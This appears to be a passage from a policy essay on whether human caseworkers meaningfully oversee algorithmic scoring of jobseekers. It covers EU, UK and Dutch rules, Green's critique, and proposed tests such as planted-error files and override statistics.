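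A jobseeker who relied on Article 86 today would probably fail. The article covers only high-risk systems, and although the European Union did not postpone Article 86 itself, it did postpone the article that defines those systems. The transition rule for existing systems is another obstacle.

The Digital Omnibus on AI does not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22, mainly to clarify when companies may automate decisions about contracts, which matters little to an employment service. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected negotiations on the proposal to take at least two to three years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

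### What regulators count as meaningful

Regulators' guidance deals more directly with caseworkers' working conditions. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guide to meaningful human intervention covers people, technology design, process and governance. According to the guide, intervention may not be meaningful if the person is under time pressure or the screen is confusing, and the person should weigh relevant facts that the algorithm didn't use. Maria's spring job is one such fact. The guide helps organisations comply with Article 22 but doesn't create new duties.

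The European Data Protection Supervisor takes the strongest position on results, expecting meaningful involvement to improve decisions. But it supervises only the EU's own institutions, and its 2025 paper discusses the technology more than it sets rules.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also allows many automated decisions that the old rule restricted, as long as people get information, a chance to object and a human review if they ask for one. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a model with Austria's inputs would still face them.

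The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its guidance on AI that, for their involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should actively weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree and can't show that they really assessed the case, their decisions may count as solely automated. This test is useful because it is based on what reviewers do, but it could also lead an agency to have its caseworkers disagree occasionally just to create evidence of oversight.

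### The rules and the five premises

The table matches each rule with the premises it comes closest to: the explanation is correct (1), it helps the caseworker spot wrong scores (2), the caseworker is willing to act (3) and has the power and time to do so (4), and overrides improve decisions (5).

| Rule | Premises it touches | What an agency can leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, after SCHUFA | 3 and 4 | Whether caseworkers disagree with the right scores |
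| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | 1 | Whether the explanation helps a caseworker |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2, 3 and 4 | Whether people do what the design allows |
| AI Act, Article 26 | 3 and 4 | Whether there is enough time, and what an override costs the caseworker |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 1 | Whether the explanation reveals mistakes |
| Dutch and UK guidance | 3 and 4, partly 2 | Whether decisions improve |

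No binding rule requires anyone to test premise 5. The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is on its own, but no article requires anyone to report the accuracy of the decisions caseworkers make with it. The Swedish caseworkers of 2022 had considerable influence over who got help, which is the standard under Article 22 of the GDPR, but they probably left jobseekers slightly worse off than the system alone would have. The Colorado child-protection teams, who seem to have made better decisions than their model would have alone, would have met that standard in the same way.

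In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice explained Article 22 partly by the risk of errors and discrimination, so the article does more than protect people from being processed by a machine. The Court also said that a law authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise and correct errors. That requirement no longer applies once a caseworker's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The GDPR's general principle that personal data must be accurate still applies, and should get Maria's two missing years into her record, but it gives the AMS no reason to check whether her caseworker's overrides do any good.

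## What an oversight requirement would have to demand

An agency can follow all of these rules without finding out whether its caseworkers catch mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, objected to this kind of rule before the EU passed the AI Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" human input.

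Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look safe without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the tools cause. He concludes that governments should stop treating the individual overseer as the main safeguard. An agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should review and approve the agency's case before the tool is used.

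### Can people do what the rules ask?

Several later studies support Green. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent doing programming tasks. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes faulty in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults, and some misread the evidence when they had it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

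People may also misunderstand what overseeing an AI involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most of them set out to grade every test themselves and compare the marks. A caseworker with ten minutes per jobseeker doesn't have time to assess each person's risk independently and compare the result with the algorithm's score.

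But "can't" is too strong. Green notes an exception, the Allegheny hotline staff who overrode many faulty scores, and the Colorado child-protection teams seem to have improved on their model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Participants in such studies usually have no colleague to ask and no client in front of them.

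Green's conclusion doesn't need such a strong claim. Oversight worked fairly well in Allegheny and badly in Poland, yet both agencies could truthfully have said that a human made the decision. If nobody can tell from the rules whether an agency's oversight works, it is reasonable to ask the agency for evidence that it does.

### Do the rules protect bad tools?

This is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. The Austrian court's 2025 ruling supports Green, since caseworkers' role on paper helped make the system lawful. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming policymakers' default safeguard in the United States. The American privacy group EPIC fears that British draft guidance leaves a loophole for systems that make all the meaningful decisions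 while a person presses a button.

Austria's regulator banned the AMS system even though caseworkers had the final say, and Poland abolished its profiles even though caseworkers could change any of them. A formal right to override also lets critics measure how often caseworkers use it. Poland's override rate of 0.58% was embarrassing only because the ministry had presented caseworkers as a check on the system.

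Regulators have accepted part of Green's argument. According to EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), an agency shouldn't put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", but a strict reading would rule out a model like the Catalan one, which is wrong about 40% of people at its wide threshold.

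### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, instead calls for criteria for overseers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Such criteria might help where caseworkers lack skill, but better caseworkers in Poland would still have had five minutes per interview and a warning on the screen.

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. The EDPS describes his six principles, which include rotating the people in supervisory roles, having several people decide together, and publishing the results of tests of oversight. His approach keeps individual overseers but comes close to Green's demand for evidence.

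Testing is expensive, though. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare it with checklists, which might ask whether there is a stop button or whether staff have heard of automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but an agency can complete one even if its staff miss all the errors. A test needs people who know how to run experiments, its results may not apply to another office, and the agency may have to repeat it whenever the model or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. They worry about the burden on small businesses, but a national employment service has enough staff and cases to run such tests.

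A more difficult objection is that nobody asks caseworkers who work without a score to prove that their judgments are accurate. If a model alone is more accurate than they are, banning it until oversight works could leave jobseekers worse off. The agency could then justify using the model by its accuracy alone, as long as it stopped telling people that caseworkers would catch the model's errors.

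Public approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence, because voters may support a tool that is hard on people they disapprove of. France's model for choosing which jobseekers to check, for example, could well be popular.

### Evidence for each premise

An agency that relies on the argument for explanations could publish one kind of evidence for each of its five premises.

| Premise | What to publish | A worrying result |
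|---|---|---|
| 1. The explanation is correct | How often changing a listed factor changes the recommendation | Listed factors matter no more than unlisted ones |
| 2. It helps caseworkers spot wrong scores | Planted errors caught and sound files challenged, with and without the explanation | No difference |
| 3. They are willing to act | Override rates by caseworker and direction | Many caseworkers with long lists never override |
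| 4. They have the power and time | Minutes per file, and override requests made and refused | Few requests, nearly all refused |
| 5. Overrides improve decisions | Outcomes of overridden cases against a fair comparison | Jobseekers do worse than if caseworkers had followed the recommendation |

The first check needs little more than computer time. Staff could take 500 files, set the factor at the top of each list to a typical value, and rerun the model with the agency's thresholds. They should also change factors in pairs, because two factors may matter only in combination. For each change, they should record whether it moved the person towards or away from the recommendation. This would have identified the factors in Sweden's first letters that counted against the result.

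Override rates for individual caseworkers are noisy. Someone who overrides 5% of recommendations in the long run will average ten overrides in 200 files, but could easily make anywhere from four to 16. Making none would be much harder to attribute to luck, since the probability is about 1 in 28,000. Even then, the rate would only be a reason to investigate further. According to EDPS, an audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which may reflect either deference or agreement.

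For the fourth premise, the agency also needs an anonymous survey to identify requests that caseworkers never made. The EDPS checklist adds two conditions that an agency could easily report on: a maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during a review.

The fifth is the hardest, since the records don't show what would have happened without the override. When places are scarce, an agency could settle some disagreements between caseworker and model at random, then compare the two groups a year later. If about half of the jobseekers would find work either way, the agency would need roughly 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. That is about 3,100 cases, less than a fifth of the overrides that Swedish caseworkers made in 2022.

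Drawing lots over Dorota's missing degree would be wrong, because her record is plainly mistaken. The lottery could cover only disputes about people's prospects, so it would leave out the overrides most likely to do good.

### A test with planted errors

Airports already test their security staff this way. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. An employment service could test a caseworker with a file in which the notes mention Dorota's degree but the record lists "no qualifications".

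Suppose caseworkers get 100 files with one planted error each, and catch 40. The 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.40 ± 0.096,

or roughly 30% to 50%. So the agency can be fairly confident that caseworkers miss at least half of such errors, but not whether their true rate is 35% or 45%. The formula also treats the files as independent. If ten caseworkers handle ten files each, and a couple of them catch nearly everything, the real uncertainty is larger.

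Testing whether explanations help takes many more files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, the agency would need about 390 faulty files with explanations and 390 without.

The number of errors caught means little unless the agency also counts how often caseworkers challenge sound files, because a caseworker who challenged every file would catch every error. Suppose caseworkers review 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, and challenge 40 of the faulty files. If they also challenge 40 of the sound files, they aren't telling the two apart. If they challenge only 10 of the sound files, they clearly are, because the challenge rates differ by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41.

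Even this second group could make decisions worse. Half the test files were faulty, but the share of wrong recommendations in real work may be much lower. The table shows the results for 1,000 real cases if the group still overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
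| 10% | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 30% | 120 | 70 | +50 |

These caseworkers improve on the model only if it is wrong more than 20% of the time. If leaving an error in place does three times as much harm as changing a right answer to a wrong one, the break-even point falls to about 8%. An agency therefore needs to know how often its model is wrong and which mistakes it most wants to avoid before it can set a pass mark for catching errors.

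Caseworkers can also challenge a score without overriding it. If a caseworker who doubts the record phones the jobseeker first, a false alarm takes ten minutes and nobody loses a training place. The agency should record both what caseworkers questioned and what they changed. If they noticed the missing degree in 60 files but corrected it in only 40, better explanations won't help with the other 20, because caseworkers had already seen the error.

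### Why test files can mislead

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well caseworkers catch mistakes. People pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and testers tend to plant errors they have already thought of. A test file also has to contain the evidence of the mistake, whereas in a real interview the caseworker may have to ask the question that reveals it.

Test files can also make caseworkers look worse than they are. With only a paper file, a caseworker can't ask follow-up questions or see a jobseeker look surprised at hearing their work history. Caseworkers may also take less care over an invented jobseeker than over a real one like Maria. An agency could use actors to play jobseekers, but that would cost more and allow fewer cases.

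*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, suggests a way to separate attention from ability. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and compares results under neutral instructions with results when reviewers are explicitly asked to audit. If caseworkers catch 40% of errors in ordinary work and 80% when asked to look for them, they have the skill but aren't using it, perhaps for lack of time. If they catch 40% either way, the problem is probably the screen or the training.

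Planted errors measure whether caseworkers notice false or missing facts, the part of the job where explanations seem most likely to help. They don't measure how well caseworkers judge the future. A baggage screener can learn immediately that there was a knife in the bag, but a tester can't create a file in which someone is certain to still be out of work next year.

Testing can also backfire. The Dutch regulator AP warned in its consultation draft that monitoring may make people less willing to question an algorithm openly. An agency would do better to publish results by office than to discipline individuals. It must also keep the planted files away from decisions about real people.

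### Does anyone require such tests?

No regulator or standards body seems to require employment services to run such tests. AP's draft suggested "mystery shopping", in which an organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether staff object, and advised testing an algorithm with its users before launch. The EDPS checklist is more specific, but it is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions. It includes planting anomalies and recording staff accuracy and speed each time, reporting error-detection rates to management, and periodically testing how staff decide without the system.

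In the *Human review* part of its audit guidance, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. In 2025, while European and international bodies were still writing standards for human oversight, Langer and colleagues warned that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

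A fairly short binding rule could require an agency to publish the five kinds of evidence, with pass marks set in advance, before it cites its caseworkers as a safeguard. Planted files can supply some of that evidence before launch, and would have given the Austrian court a better basis for its decision than training slides. Evidence about outcomes has to come from a pilot, so permission to use the system should expire unless the agency produces that evidence.

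### Other ways to catch mistakes

Instead of relying on caseworkers to check each score, an agency that fails these tests could tell them what happened to their jobseekers. This costs little, but caseworkers would learn from it slowly. A caseworker who sees 500 people a year and overrides 13.5% of recommendations makes about 68 overrides. If 60% of them turn out right, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 72%, so most caseworkers couldn't tell from one year's feedback whether they are good at overriding. They would learn more from results pooled by office and by reason for the override.

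Jobseekers could also correct the facts before the decision. The agency would send Maria the values it holds about her, ask about recent courses and job offers, and give her a week to reply. If 200 jobseekers in 1,000 reported a mistake, roughly what Sweden's manual check of case files would suggest, and each correction took ten minutes, the corrections would take 33 hours. A caseworker who spent five minutes checking every file would need 83 hours. Asking jobseekers would delay decisions by a week and be somewhat unfair to people who don't open official letters or can't read them easily. Some people might give answers designed to get them more help, as the Polish ministry feared, though the agency could ask for a certificate or payslip.

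Regular audits can find faults that no caseworker or jobseeker could see, such as percentages that are too high for everyone. Auditors can rerun the model on every record, which should expose a technical fault like the one in Allegheny. But they can read only some of the case notes. The EDPS checklist gives a sample of 10% of decision logs as an example. If a problem affects 20 decisions in 10,000, a random 10% sample has about a one in eight chance of missing all of them. Audits also come after the decision, so the people they identify may already have lost a place, and the agency would need a budget to put that right.

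Finally, the agency could use no score at all. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of replies to the Dutch consultation, records that several respondents asked whether an algorithm is a suitable tool for a given decision. AP had deliberately left that question out of its draft, while Green wants agencies to answer it first. Without the score, the agency would lose a prediction that is usually better than a caseworker's, and caseworkers' own prejudices would remain.

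How much this matters depends on what the agency does with the prediction. Sweden's system did only slightly better than choosing at random. An agency with enough places for nearly everyone who wants one could let jobseekers ask for one. An agency that can help only a tenth of them has to choose, and without a score it would have to use caseworkers' judgement, fixed rules, a lottery or a waiting period.
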